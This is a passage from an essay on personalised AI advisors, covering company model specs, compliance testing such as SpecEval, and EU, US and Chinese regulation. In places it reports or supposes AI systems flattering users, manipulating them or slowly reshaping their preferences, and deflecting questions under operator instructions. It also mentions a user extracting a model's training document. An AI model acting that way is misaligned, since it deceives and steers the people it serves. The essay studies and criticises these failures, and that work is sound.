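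Much of the disagreement goes away if the advisor keeps facts separate from duties. The shortfall in Teresa's pay matters whatever she wants to become, so telling her about it doesn't push anyone's politics. The advisor can also tell her where workers can complain and what protection they have against retaliation. Whether she *ought* to complain, for the sake of her colleagues or the next person in her job, is a different question. She may have two children and no savings, and she would bear the consequences if her manager cut her shifts. An advisor that pressed her to confront him would be using her for a cause, even if the cause was good.

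So Lang is right to reject the third constraint if it means advisors should urge people to do their civic duty. A weaker version would forbid advisors to leave out facts about a person's legal rights or working conditions just because she asked only about her feelings. Lang could accept this version without giving up personalization.

A tester could check for the omission by giving an advisor Teresa's story a few hundred times, including the unpaid hours but always asking about resilience, and counting how often the reply mentions pay. She should also run a version in which Teresa's pay is fair, to see whether the advisor blames the employer even then, which would be a different bias. The check matters most when the employer supplies the advisor, for instance as a wellness benefit, because the company paying for the product would then benefit if pay never came up.

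### Whether AI should aim at flourishing

Lang wants an advisor to help each user with that user's own aims. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader proposal that human flourishing should be a goal of AI development in general. The group, which includes people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that work on making AI safe has concentrated on what systems must not do. It compares the field to psychology, which spent most of the twentieth century on mental illness before some psychologists began to study what makes lives go well.

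Their case is partly practical. Developers who only prevent harm must address flattery, distraction and false confidence one at a time, often after they have caused harm. A system trained towards a positive goal might avoid many of these faults without a separate rule for each. They point to research in which positive psychology also reduced psychiatric symptoms. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that training a model to promote flourishing makes it flatter people less. The faulty GPT-4o update shows how this approach could fail if a developer mistakes users' approval for their flourishing.

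Laukkonen and colleagues describe a range of AI behaviour, from harmful to supportive of flourishing. They want AI to move out of the large region in between, where a system is merely "not-unsafe". A follower of Shklar would be more inclined to keep advisors in that region, because an advisor that has no goal for people leaves them room to pursue their own.

The group recognises the danger of paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. A system could hide its idea of a good life, push everyone towards a few values and justify the pressure as kindness. To address this, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. They also want many centres of oversight, so that no single company or state defines flourishing for everyone.

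The case for letting an advisor help people grow rests mostly on their consent, which runs into the Anchoring Problem. Suppose a man authorises an advisor to help him become more ambitious, and two years later he wants to spend his evenings with his daughter. Either the authorisation has lapsed or this is the kind of temptation he wanted help resisting, and someone has to decide which. Consent is also weak when it is inferred from a default setting. A company that turned on guidance for everyone and let people opt out could claim that millions had agreed to it, when they had merely left the setting on.

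A system that gives good advice may be harder to resist than one that gives bad advice. Cass Sunstein has proposed an AI "Choice Engine" that would correct for people's biases while leaving all their options open. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that the proposal's greatest danger is that it works. If the engine is usually right, overriding it starts to "feel like pride", and people gradually stop wanting to, so they would seldom use the options left open to them. Koralus would have personal AI ask questions that prompt people to think, instead of nudging them towards an answer. That leaves more of the thinking to the user, but questions can steer too. Asking Teresa "What helps you calm down?" would lead her to a very different conclusion than asking "Who decides your hours?"

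Anyone who wants advisors to promote growth also needs a way to measure it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), which the organisation calls a rough research note, describes recommendation systems trained to meet people's considered values and win their long-term endorsement. Long-term endorsement is a better target than immediate approval, but an advisor can also win it by slowly changing what people want. After a year of nightly conversations, Ruth might sincerely endorse them all because they had changed what she wants.

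So far, there is little evidence that general chatbots help people grow. The review *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* finds that most research concerns purpose-built coaching systems, with little direct evidence on general models used for coaching. On moral advice, *Limitations of Computational Morality* reports that there are few studies of advisors' influence, and notes that AI can subtly sway people's moral judgments. In the British trial, people who received personalised advice ended up no better off than people who chatted about hobbies.

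These considerations favour putting the prevention of harm first while still allowing an advisor to help people grow. An advisor may help with growth when the user has asked for it, can see what the advisor is aiming for and can cancel the help without having to argue. It should prevent cruelty, manipulation and arbitrary influence even without a request, because people who need protection from these harms often don't know it.

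### What an advisor can't decide for someone

Even an advisor that met those conditions might be attempting something impossible. Earlier in 2025, Queloz had argued in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that values don't fit together the way facts about geography do. A model that has learned that Paris is west of Prague can fill a gap in its knowledge by inferring that Prague is east of Paris. But knowing that a woman put honesty before kindness when her sister asked about a dress doesn't reveal what she will, or should, put first when her dying father asks whether she has forgiven him. An advisor that extrapolates from her past choices may therefore go wrong even if its record of them is accurate.

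Queloz also distinguishes two meanings of "What should I do?" It can mean which action the relevant considerations favour, which somebody else can answer. It can also mean what I, knowing all this, am going to treat as most important, and only the person who has to act can answer that. In his example, someone choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting lists every argument for each, but still has to find out which of them matter most to him. He can't avoid this by resolving to always obey a reliable AI, because he would still have to decide when and how to follow its advice.

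Lang thinks this objection succeeds only against an advisor that dictates. He agrees with Queloz that AI can help people carry the burden of choosing but shouldn't relieve them of it, and says that co-reasoning leaves the decision with the user. He is right as a matter of logic. Someone who asks a wise aunt for advice still has to decide what to do with it, and that isn't a reason for her to withhold it.

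The greater danger is how the advice sounds. "Your aspirational self would choose philosophy" sounds like an answer to a question only the user can answer. Lang himself worries that people may believe what an advisor says about them because it seems to know them well, and that believing it may make it true. He would have advisors use a cautious style by default. They could go further and stop speaking for the person the user wants to be. For example, an advisor could say, "You've turned down three office jobs, and each time you said you'd miss teaching," which gives the user the same evidence but lets him draw the conclusion.

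The ethicist Muriel Leuenberger goes further in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (2025). According to Queloz's summary in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), she argues that because practical decisions are so personal, developers should build generalist moral advisors instead of personalized ones. The argument has some merit, although it sounds backwards. When an openly utilitarian chatbot tells a man to give away a third of his salary, he knows that the advice comes from a theory and has to ask whether he accepts it. If an advisor tells him that his own better self would give the money away, he may feel that he has already agreed. Queloz argues that both kinds of advisor have fundamental limits.

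But a generalist advisor's advice can be useless if it ignores a person's circumstances. An advisor can know that Teresa has two children and works 44 hours a week without modelling her ideal self. Tailoring advice to such facts is less risky than tailoring it to her values, although it still gives the company information it could misuse.

In *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, Leuenberger also warns that people who constantly use AI to find the music, career or political candidate they like may eventually forget how to do it themselves. This is a prediction. Requests for decisions rose among the 52 people who shared their chat histories, but that doesn't show that any of them had lost the ability to choose. Still, the warning suggests that we could test whether an advisor helps people grow by seeing whether they need it less after a year, as most people do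 with a good mentor. A company that earns its money from subscriptions or advertising has little reason to aim for that.

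## Company rules and law: how the standards are written, tested and enforced

A developer's written rules partly determine whether an AI advisor leaves people able to decide for themselves. Together, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution address most of the harms described so far. Legislatures have also started to write rules, mainly for companion apps, therapy and conversations about suicide.

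### What the two documents ask of a model

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These values often conflict, so the Spec also ranks instructions. An earlier version from October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives each rule one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule, and only OpenAI can change a "system" rule. Operators can override rules at the third level, and users can override those at the fourth. The model may set aside a "guideline", the lowest level, if the context suggests that the user would want it to.

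In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new Spec with the old one and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged and the top-level prohibitions identical. The October 2025 text is therefore probably still a reasonable guide to how OpenAI wants its models to give advice.

Anthropic's constitution has only a few absolute prohibitions, which concern catastrophes such as weapons of mass destruction. For nearly everything else, it gives Anthropic's reasons and relies on Claude's judgment. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI as relying on rules of action and Anthropic as relying on good character. He thinks this difference grew in October, when OpenAI cut passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, and he regrets the cut. Shklar trusted outside restraints more than the good character of people in power, so someone who shares her outlook might regret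 it less.

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | OpenAI will not allow manipulation with its models, and a model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own | Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason |
| Flattery | The model should not adopt a point of view because it thinks the user wants to hear it | Claude should not flatter people or encourage reliance that they would not endorse on reflection |
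| User autonomy | The model should help with big decisions without making them for the user | Claude should respect decisions that are the user's to make, but also care about the user's long-term wellbeing |
| Distress | The model should acknowledge the person's feelings, offer crisis resources where appropriate and never quit the conversation | Claude should point to emergency help when a life is at risk, whatever the operator has instructed |
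| Third parties | The model should not mislead them or reveal the user's private information to them | Claude should be honest and considerate towards them even when it acts for the user |

The documents differ most clearly on lying. In the 2025 Spec, honesty is a default that an operator can override with an explicit instruction. In one example, an operator tells a chatbot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, Fred replies that it isn't sure. OpenAI marks this reply as correct, though it warns operators that misleading people may break its usage policies. Anthropic lets an operator give Claude another name and keep the underlying model confidential, but Claude should not deny being Claude or tell white lies. Which model Fred runs on matters little to most people, but an operator could use the same permission to make an advisor deflect questions about commissions, unless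 the usage policies prohibited this.

Under the 2025 Spec, the model must never quit a conversation about mental health. One of the families suing OpenAI complains that ChatGPT did not end such a conversation, so a model could follow the rule and still do what the family objects to. The evidence on refusals supports OpenAI's rule for a short conversation with someone in danger, but the rule is less clearly right after months of conversations that have made the person worse.

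Both documents say less about people outside the conversation. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example from the new Spec in which a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. That rule protects the user, but it would not help Daniel, whose former partner wants to use his father's insults against him. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes comes closer to protecting him, because it lets the model point out that someone might regret sending an angry email, but it works only if his former partner has second thoughts. Beyond that, Daniel's protection would depend on the value of care, which includes attention to the people a reply affects.

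In the new Spec, OpenAI also takes a position on the dispute between Lang and Queloz. It wants models to consider what users would think after reflection, and to raise anything those users may have overlooked. But it says a model undermines a person's agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and that a model should not treat a predicted decision as one the user has already made. Under this rule, an advisor could still remind the lapsed vegetarian of her old aim, but could not hold her to it until she had argued for abandoning it.

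Cornelißen describes further rules on memory. The model should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, and should not turn a single request into a permanent preference. If users ask how it used their history, it should answer fully and accurately. Such an answer would help a user challenge a claim about "132 prior occasions", if the model can identify which memories shaped its reply.

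### One rule from text to behaviour

A written rule affects users only after the company trains a model on it and releases that model. The rule against making people's decisions for them shows what can go wrong in these steps.

In the 2025 Spec, this rule belongs to a root-level section on respecting people's ties to the real world. In the example, a user isn't sure she still likes her boyfriend and asks whether to break up with him. The approved reply tells her that only she can decide and asks when her feelings began to change. The rejected reply tells her that if she is asking, the relationship is already over.

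**Training.** OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec and, according to Newsroom America, is exploring new methods for teaching the values behind it. A developer could generate many versions of the question and have a model grade the replies against the rule, as Anthropic did with its relationship dilemmas. But the trained model might learn the phrase "only you can decide" without learning when it is appropriate. Suppose a woman adds that her boyfriend has twice locked her out of the flat at night and taken her phone. She still has to decide, but the advisor should tell her that this behaviour is dangerous and help her find somewhere safe to go, not just ask when her feelings changed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A model would learn more from a pair of examples, one with the boyfriend's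 dangerous behaviour and one without, than from either alone.

If few test cases involve violence, a high overall score can hide a model's failure on them. Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 conversations, 20 of which involve violence, and the model always replies "only you can decide." It passes the other 180 and scores 90%, but fails all 20 that involve violence. The developer would have to report those 20 separately to show this.

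Once a model is released, operators can't switch off a root rule, at least on paper, but they can change a lot else. The 2025 Spec lets them replace the model's default objectivity with a point of view, and acknowledges that users may not know. An operator could make an app that consistently favours saving a marriage. Without ever telling a wife what to do, the model could raise only considerations that favour staying.

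Users may not like the rule, since the people Cheng, Lam and colleagues tested showed no preference for restrained replies. A developer that keeps training on approval ratings after release may therefore gradually make the model less likely to follow the rule, even without changing the Spec. Unless the developer tests for the rule before each release, it may not notice the change, as happened with OpenAI's flattering update.

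### How researchers measure whether models follow the rules

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such gaps in 16 models from six developers. They argued that, at a minimum, a company's model should satisfy the company's rules as judged by the company's own model. They call this three-way consistency.

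The method has four steps:

1. The researchers split each rulebook into separate statements. They got 46 from OpenAI's Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution and 23 from Google's rules.
2. For each statement, GPT-4.1 invented situations that would test it and wrote prompts for them. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, chosen to draw out both good and bad replies, and checked a small sample by hand.
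3. The models under test answered the resulting 2,360 prompts.
4. A judge model read the statement, the prompt and the reply, and decided whether the reply complied.

Models followed their own company's rules 81.6% of the time for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on some rules that matter for advice, including rules on political manipulation and on advice that normally requires a licence. Scores were similar when averaged over judges from all three companies, so the results don't seem to depend on judges scoring their own company's models too generously.

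These figures don't show which company's model gives the safest advice. The researchers tested each model against its own company's rules, so a company could raise its score by writing easier ones. Google's rules came from Sparrow, a research chatbot that DeepMind described in 2022, and Anthropic's came from its 2023 constitution. The companies have since replaced the models and most of the rules. Because the researchers picked prompts that would provoke some failures, the scores also don't measure how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use.

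The judges sometimes apply the rules too literally. Under OpenAI's statement on imminent harm, the model was supposed to offer generic safety advice and disclaim expertise. When a user needed to know how to perform CPR, the models explained it, and the judges failed them for it. Ahmed and colleagues regard this as a fault in the wording. A developer that used the same judge to train its next model would teach that model to withhold instructions that could save a life.

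Twenty prompts also give an imprecise score for any single rule. If a model passes 16 of 20, its true pass rate on prompts of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92%. Twenty prompts are enough to find a rule that a model ignores, but too few to detect a drop in compliance from 90 to 80%.

Testers need far more conversations to detect rare failures. Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk to users' beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. At that rate, a random sample of 20 would have less than a 2% chance of containing a case, and a tester would need about 3,900 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Prompts designed to provoke the failure reduce this number, but only for failures the tester has thought of.

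Testing for unequal treatment also requires pairs of conversations, because a judge that sees one reply at a time can't detect it. The 2025 Spec illustrates its root rule on fairness with a student's proof that should get the same mark whether the name on it is Mike or Maria. A mark of 4.5 out of 5 for Maria looks reasonable until someone compares it with Mike's 5. Tests for flattery need pairs too, since a warm reply to the mother in the quarrel over dinner may seem fair if the judge never sees what the model told her sister.

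Ahmed and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. This is a serious omission for advice, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. A realistic test of a personalized advisor would also need months of stored history and the instructions a commercial operator might add.

### A proposal for important decisions

The rules in both documents have to cover routine requests, such as help with spreadsheets and recipes, as well as personal decisions such as divorce. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft text for high-stakes decisions. Forethought calls the work exploratory and its conclusions very tentative. It invented situations, wrote the advice it would hope for in each, and compared that advice with replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

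The main finding was that the chatbots answered too soon, often giving a detailed analysis when they could have recognised that they knew too little. Under the draft rules, an advisor facing an unusually consequential decision would first ask whether the person should make it this quickly, alone and with this information. It would point out options between the two the person had named. It could mention a bias, but as something anyone in that position might have, not as an accusation.

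This fits the British trial, where people were no more cautious when the stakes were higher. An advisor that pointed out the stakes might make people somewhat more cautious, but nobody has tested this. The reminders could also become tiresome, and Forethought suggests reserving them for major decisions and asking whether the user would be grateful for the interruption, now or in hindsight. Gratitude in hindsight is a weak safeguard for someone like Ruth, because her advisor may have changed what she is grateful for.

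Unlike OpenAI's break-up example, Forethought's draft would have the advisor give a recommendation if the user wants one and has given enough context. That seems right for many decisions. Someone who has described two job offers in detail and asks which looks better will learn little from hearing that only they can decide. A recommendation still leaves the decision to the user, as long as the advisor gives its reasons and the user can easily disagree.

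A more controversial part would let the advisor act on its own view of what is good for society. It could raise a consideration the user hadn't asked about, as long as it said that this was a separate point. In one example, an executive asks how to divide computing power between teams. The advisor favors the safety team and says this is partly because of the benefit to society. When the executive disagrees, the advisor objects once and then helps.

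OpenAI's Spec forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own. Disclosure makes Forethought's version less troubling, but the experiments on open persuasion suggest that an AI can persuade people even when they know it is trying to. Repeating the same preference to every executive or every person choosing a career would also bias them all in the same direction, as can happen when one advisor replaces a thousand. The format works better for facts. For example, "One thing I'll flag separately" would be a good way to tell Teresa that her employer may owe her wages when she has only asked how to become more resilient.

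### The European ban on manipulation

The EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. For the ban to apply to an advisor, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
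3. As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can't avoid the rule just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour, because an effect is enough to meet the second condition. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. This fits Klenk's account of manipulation by function.

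Ruth's case would probably fail on the fourth condition, significant harm, because she lost only an hour's sleep over the advisor's line about lonely nights. If she no longer phoned her sister after a year of such evenings, the harm might qualify, since the guidelines let regulators consider cumulative effects and how hard the harm is to reverse. But the regulator would then have to show that the advisor, and not the divorce, had isolated her, and most of the evidence would be on the company's servers.

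A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it too has a threshold of significant harm. It covers a teenager or someone in severe poverty more clearly than someone who is lonely after a divorce. The ban does not list such loneliness, although a lawyer might argue that it is a social situation.

Fines for violating either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €700 million. The Act lets anyone who suspects a violation complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. It does not itself give victims compensation, but Europeans will be able to seek it under a revised directive on product liability, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026. The directive recognises medically certified psychological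 harm. It also treats software as a product, so a European family should not have to argue over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, as the American families are doing.

In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend, €5 million for processing people's data without a proper legal basis and failing to check their ages. This was an early European penalty against a companion app. It came under data protection law, and the violations were much easier to prove than manipulation would have been.

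### State laws in the United States

American states have regulated particular products instead of manipulation in general. The table describes four laws as the states enacted them.

| Law | What it covers | Main duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, from January 2026 | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship | Tell users it is an AI if they might think otherwise; publish and follow a protocol on suicide and self-harm; remind known minors to take a break every three hours | People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
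| New York, from November 2025 | Systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind all users every three hours that they are not talking to a human | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| Illinois, from August 2025 | Therapy that uses AI | Leave therapy to licensed professionals, who may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients | Up to $10,000 per violation |
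| Utah, from May 2025 | Chatbots that offer something like mental health therapy | Disclose that it is an AI; label advertising and don't use what people write to target it | Up to $2,500 per violation |

A general chatbot may or may not count as a companion under New York's law, which defines one as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted emotional questions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Ruth's advisor does all three. If a chatbot waits for the user to bring up feelings, its maker could argue that the law doesn't apply, even if people regularly confide in the chatbot.

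The California and New York laws mostly address suicide risk and the possibility that people forget they are talking to a machine. Neither law stops a companion from prolonging a goodbye. An earlier version of the California bill would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people coming back, but legislators removed the restriction. Ruth's advisor could keep her up for an hour every night without triggering New York's three-hour reminder. The reminder would do little for her anyway, since she already knows the advisor isn't human.

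The Illinois law has a drawback for people who can't afford a therapist. It allows self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so an ordinary conversation about sadness should be safe. But a company worried about a $10,000 fine might have its model turn people away, and the research on refusals suggests that this can do harm too. Utah instead regulated how mental health chatbots operate. Its advertising rule is unusual among these laws because it addresses the use of an advisor's position to sell things.

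Much of the litigation so far relies on older law. The families suing OpenAI use personal injury law, and the states suing it mainly use laws against misleading claims.

### China's approach to human-like services

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The draft would bar providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or create addiction. Companion services would have to let people leave easily and without obstruction, and providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If someone explicitly threatened suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Services with more than a million registered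 users would need a security assessment, and regulators could order a provider that refused to correct violations to suspend its service.

Unlike the European ban, the Chinese draft prohibited the tactic itself, whether or not anyone could show significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues take a similar approach. A tester could check the draft's rule on leaving by saying goodbye to an AI companion 200 times, as De Freitas and colleagues did. Regulators often revise such drafts before they take effect.

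The draft also required services to respect "core socialist values" and banned content that the state considers a threat to national security or social order. The regulator that stops a company from keeping Ruth up at night could also decide what an advisor may tell her about politics or religion. State rules can reduce a company's power over users while increasing the government's, and Shklar would have worried more about the government's power than about companion apps.

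### Which harm the rules cover least

The table sets the rules against the three harms. It leaves out China because the final wording matters too much.

| Harm | Company rule | Legal rule | Who can complain | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | Guidance on distress and self-harm; some care for third parties | Suicide protocols in California and New York; ordinary injury law | Injured users and bereaved families; New York's attorney general | Damages, court orders and penalties |
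| Manipulation | Prohibited by both companies | EU ban, if significant harm is at least likely | Anyone in the EU, to a national authority | Large fines and withdrawal of the system |
| Arbitrary influence | OpenAI's rules on fairness and having no agenda; Anthropic's ban on manipulation where the influence is also manipulative | Bans on hidden advertising; duties of loyalty in finance; Utah's advertising rule | In principle a misled customer, but few would know | Mostly finding another advisor |

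People are least protected against arbitrary influence. Consumer law in Europe and the United States restricts hidden advertising, so an advisor that recommended a dating service in return for secret payments would probably break it. But those rules concern commercial deception, so they don't stop a company from making its advisor slightly more likely to recommend divorce or saving money because someone there believes this is good for people. American and European law imposes duties of loyalty on some financial advisers, but no law in the table imposes one on an AI advisor that someone consults about their marriage.

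The law also offers little protection against arbitrary variation in advice. Discrimination law limits when lenders and employers can treat men and women differently. It may not apply to an AI advisor that encourages men to quit a bad job and women to stay, because the advisor makes no decision about them. OpenAI's fairness rule does cover this case, but users can't sue OpenAI just for breaking it.

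The protections in the other two rows are weaker than they look. There are real remedies for cruelty when someone dies, but far fewer when a father uses an advisor to shame his son. The ban on manipulation carries very large fines, but a company can slightly manipulate millions of people without anyone being able to show significant harm to any one of them. Still, people who suffer either harm often know that something happened, while someone whose advisor slightly favored one side has no way to find out, and nobody else has a duty to check.

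### Whether rules that a company can rewrite are contestable

Queloz wants the public to be able to challenge the norms that an advisor follows. For that, people need to be able to see the rules, object to them and get them changed. The two companies do much better at letting people see the rules than at letting them get the rules changed.

Both documents are public, and anyone may copy them. OpenAI also keeps old versions and a list of changes, which let Mowshowitz notice that the rule about controlling side effects had dropped from root to user level. This is more than most companies publish about how they influence their customers. But publication can lag behind use. People were taking advice from Claude Opus 4.5 before they could read the long account of its values that had shaped it. According to Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, a user named Richard Weiss got the model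 to reproduce this text in late 2025. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and released the full constitution in January.

Models may also follow rules other than the published ones. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it. OpenAI's 2025 commitment to let people see the important rules behind a model's behaviour covers its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages other companies that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it. An operator can mark its instructions as confidential, and the model should then neither confirm nor deny that they exist. OpenAI says people can always use ChatGPT instead, but that doesn't help someone who doesn't know that her counselling app has instructions she would want to avoid.

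*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also asking the public where they disagree with the balance in its new Spec. This invites useful criticism, but OpenAI chooses which comments to act on, and those who respond are likely to be enthusiasts and professionals. The care worker who asked about resilience is unlikely to read a long policy document and comment on it, though the rules on what an advisor should tell her about her pay affect her more than they affect most of the people who will.

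Only OpenAI can write root rules, and nobody outside the company can make it change any rule. It needed no one's agreement to rewrite the Spec in October. OpenAI defends its ranking of instructions by arguing that if its models obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. That is a good reason to give users a lot of freedom, but OpenAI still decides which rules they can't override and how the model behaves for the great majority who never change a default.

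Published rules give outsiders some leverage. Journalists can quote them when a model breaks them, and researchers can turn them into tests, as Ahmed and colleagues did. If a company advertises that its products follow its rules and they don't, a state can accuse it of misleading customers, much as several states now accuse OpenAI over its safety claims. OpenAI's admission that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec is honest but makes such a case harder to win. A company facing a lawsuit over a rule could also make the next version vaguer.

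The Spec and the constitution make the companies easier to criticise but don't make them answerable. Publishing the rules is better than keeping them secret, but a company that can withdraw them at will still holds what republican political theory calls arbitrary power. To make the company answerable, someone outside it would need the power to block or reverse changes to its rules. A company could keep control of style and ordinary defaults, but agree not to weaken its rules on manipulation, fairness or paid influence without the consent of an independent body that users could petition. Legislators could require this without writing the advice themselves, which would limit the company's power without handing it to the government.

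## Objections to judging AI advisors by liberal political criteria

A company could object that it isn't a government, though letting an outside body block changes to its rules treats it a little like one. Some philosophers would add that every advisor shapes its users, so no rule can keep influence out of advice. Others would say that a concern with free choice suits only people who think their decisions are theirs alone. If any of these objections is right, Shklar's kind of standard doesn't fit AI advisors at all, which makes them more serious than the charges that her politics is complacent or that avoiding harm is too low a standard for an advisor.

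### A company is not a state

OpenAI cannot jail, tax or conscript anyone. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's advice about a marriage can ignore it, close the window or ask Claude, and nobody made them sign up. Most people are born into a state, however, and leaving it may take years and another government's permission. Political philosophers worked out demanding standards for states, such as due process and the consent of the governed, because states can use force on people who never agreed to join. Applying those standards to a chatbot seems as misplaced as applying them to a bookshop.

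Rawls's work supports this objection. He applied his principles of justice to the "basic structure", meaning a society's main institutions taken together, and not directly to the internal life of each association. On his view, a church may not burn heretics, but it may expel them and needn't elect its bishops. By the same reasoning, a liberal government should not force every AI advisor to be liberal. It should, for example, let a Catholic company build an advisor that never encourages anyone to remarry after a divorce. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, count companies' right to free speech among the reasons political neutrality may not be desirable.

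But Rawls singled out the basic structure because its effects are "so profound and present from the start" (*A Theory of Justice*). That reason depends on an institution's effects on people's lives, not on who owns it. A small Catholic app has little effect on people who don't use it, but a general chatbot that teenagers consult about their first relationship, and their parents about a divorce, might come to have a profound one. It is too early to say that any chatbot has reached that point, since personal advice is still a modest share of what people use chatbots for. Still, Rawls's argument leaves room for a private company to become important enough to count as part of the basic structure.

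The best-known argument for applying political standards to companies concerns employers. In *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (2015), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls their rule over workers "private government". The Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'* gives her definition of the term as "government that has arbitrary, unaccountable power over those it governs". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Private Government* reports her estimate that a quarter of employees already understand that they live under a dictatorship at work, and that another 55% would find out after one oppressive managerial decision.

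The comparison with chatbots is imperfect, because an employer can take away someone's income and a chatbot can't. Seth Lazar's argument in *Lecture I* (2024) doesn't depend on threats. He defines governing as settling on, implementing and enforcing the norms that make an institution or community what it is. Lazar thinks that when a company trains a model to refuse certain requests, it is governing the user rather than the model, because the user loses the option of getting that kind of help.

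He illustrates the point with Pre-Emptopolis, an imaginary online world whose designers have made it impossible to break the rules. Nobody can hit anyone or steal anything, and messages that break the rules never arrive. The world needs no police, punishments or even laws, but its residents could still reasonably ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible. If so, the right to govern is not only a question about force, and a company can't dismiss that question by pointing out that it cannot imprison anyone.

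Pre-Emptopolis is much more confining than any chatbot, because users can still write the messages a chatbot refuses to draft. The closest equivalent in advice is an option the advisor never mentions. A couple who hear only about staying together or divorcing may never think of a trial separation, and they can't object to a rule against mentioning it if they don't know the rule exists.

Lazar's framework also fits some kinds of advice better than others. He is mainly interested in "algorithmic intermediaries", systems that carry and reshape communication between people. He excludes AI that only supplies analysis for somebody's decision, such as a risk score that a judge reads when deciding whether to grant bail. An advisor that drafts a wife's messages to her husband and summarises his replies is clearly an intermediary. An advisor that only helps her think through a career change looks more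 like the risk score, although Lazar says that models such as Claude and ChatGPT govern their users.

### What a company would have to justify

Lazar asks what the holder of any power uses it for, how they exercise it, and who gave them the right to it. He thinks companies that align their models with human values answer the first question at best. They might choose good values, but they alone choose those values and can change them.

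Some of Lazar's evidence is out of date. He described the principles behind Claude as a hodgepodge that included Apple's terms of service, and OpenAI's rules as secret. Anthropic and OpenAI now both publish their rules, which partly answers the question of how they use their power. But Anthropic's reliance on Claude's judgment strengthens his separate worry that a model interprets vague principles for millions of people and nobody can hold it to account as they could an official.

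His standard for who may govern is the hardest to accept. He holds that the right to govern must come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures. His example is the board Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it lacks authority because Facebook itself chose to create it. An independent body that guarded an AI company's rules would have the same defect if the company set it up voluntarily, but not if a legislature did.

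Requiring democratic permission for the advice itself would go too far. A global chatbot's users have no shared legislature, and a government that could authorise advice about marriage could also dictate it. Companies could use an exception in Lazar's own theory, which says that when someone properly has sole authority over an area, it is enough that they made the decision, however they made it. A company can reasonably claim that authority over its chatbot's tone or sense of humour. It has a much weaker claim to decide in private whether millions of people should lean towards or against divorce, because those decisions belong to the people in the marriages.

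### Whether users can really leave

Consent would settle much of the matter if people could easily withdraw it. According to the Economic Policy Institute's account of Anderson's argument, leaving is viable for only a small minority of workers. Raekstad's review of Anderson's book lists four remedies that Anderson considers, including leaving. The table applies all four to AI advisors.

| Anderson's remedy | What it could mean for an AI advisor | Where it could fail |
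|---|---|---|
| Exit | Users can take their history to a competitor | They may not notice that they have a reason to go |
| Rule of law | The company publishes its rules and gives notice of changes | The model may not follow them |
| Constitutional rights | Some limits, such as a ban on taking money to sway personal decisions, bind the company itself | Somebody has to enforce them |
| Voice | Users and the people their decisions affect have a say in the rules | Organised groups may drown out everyone else |

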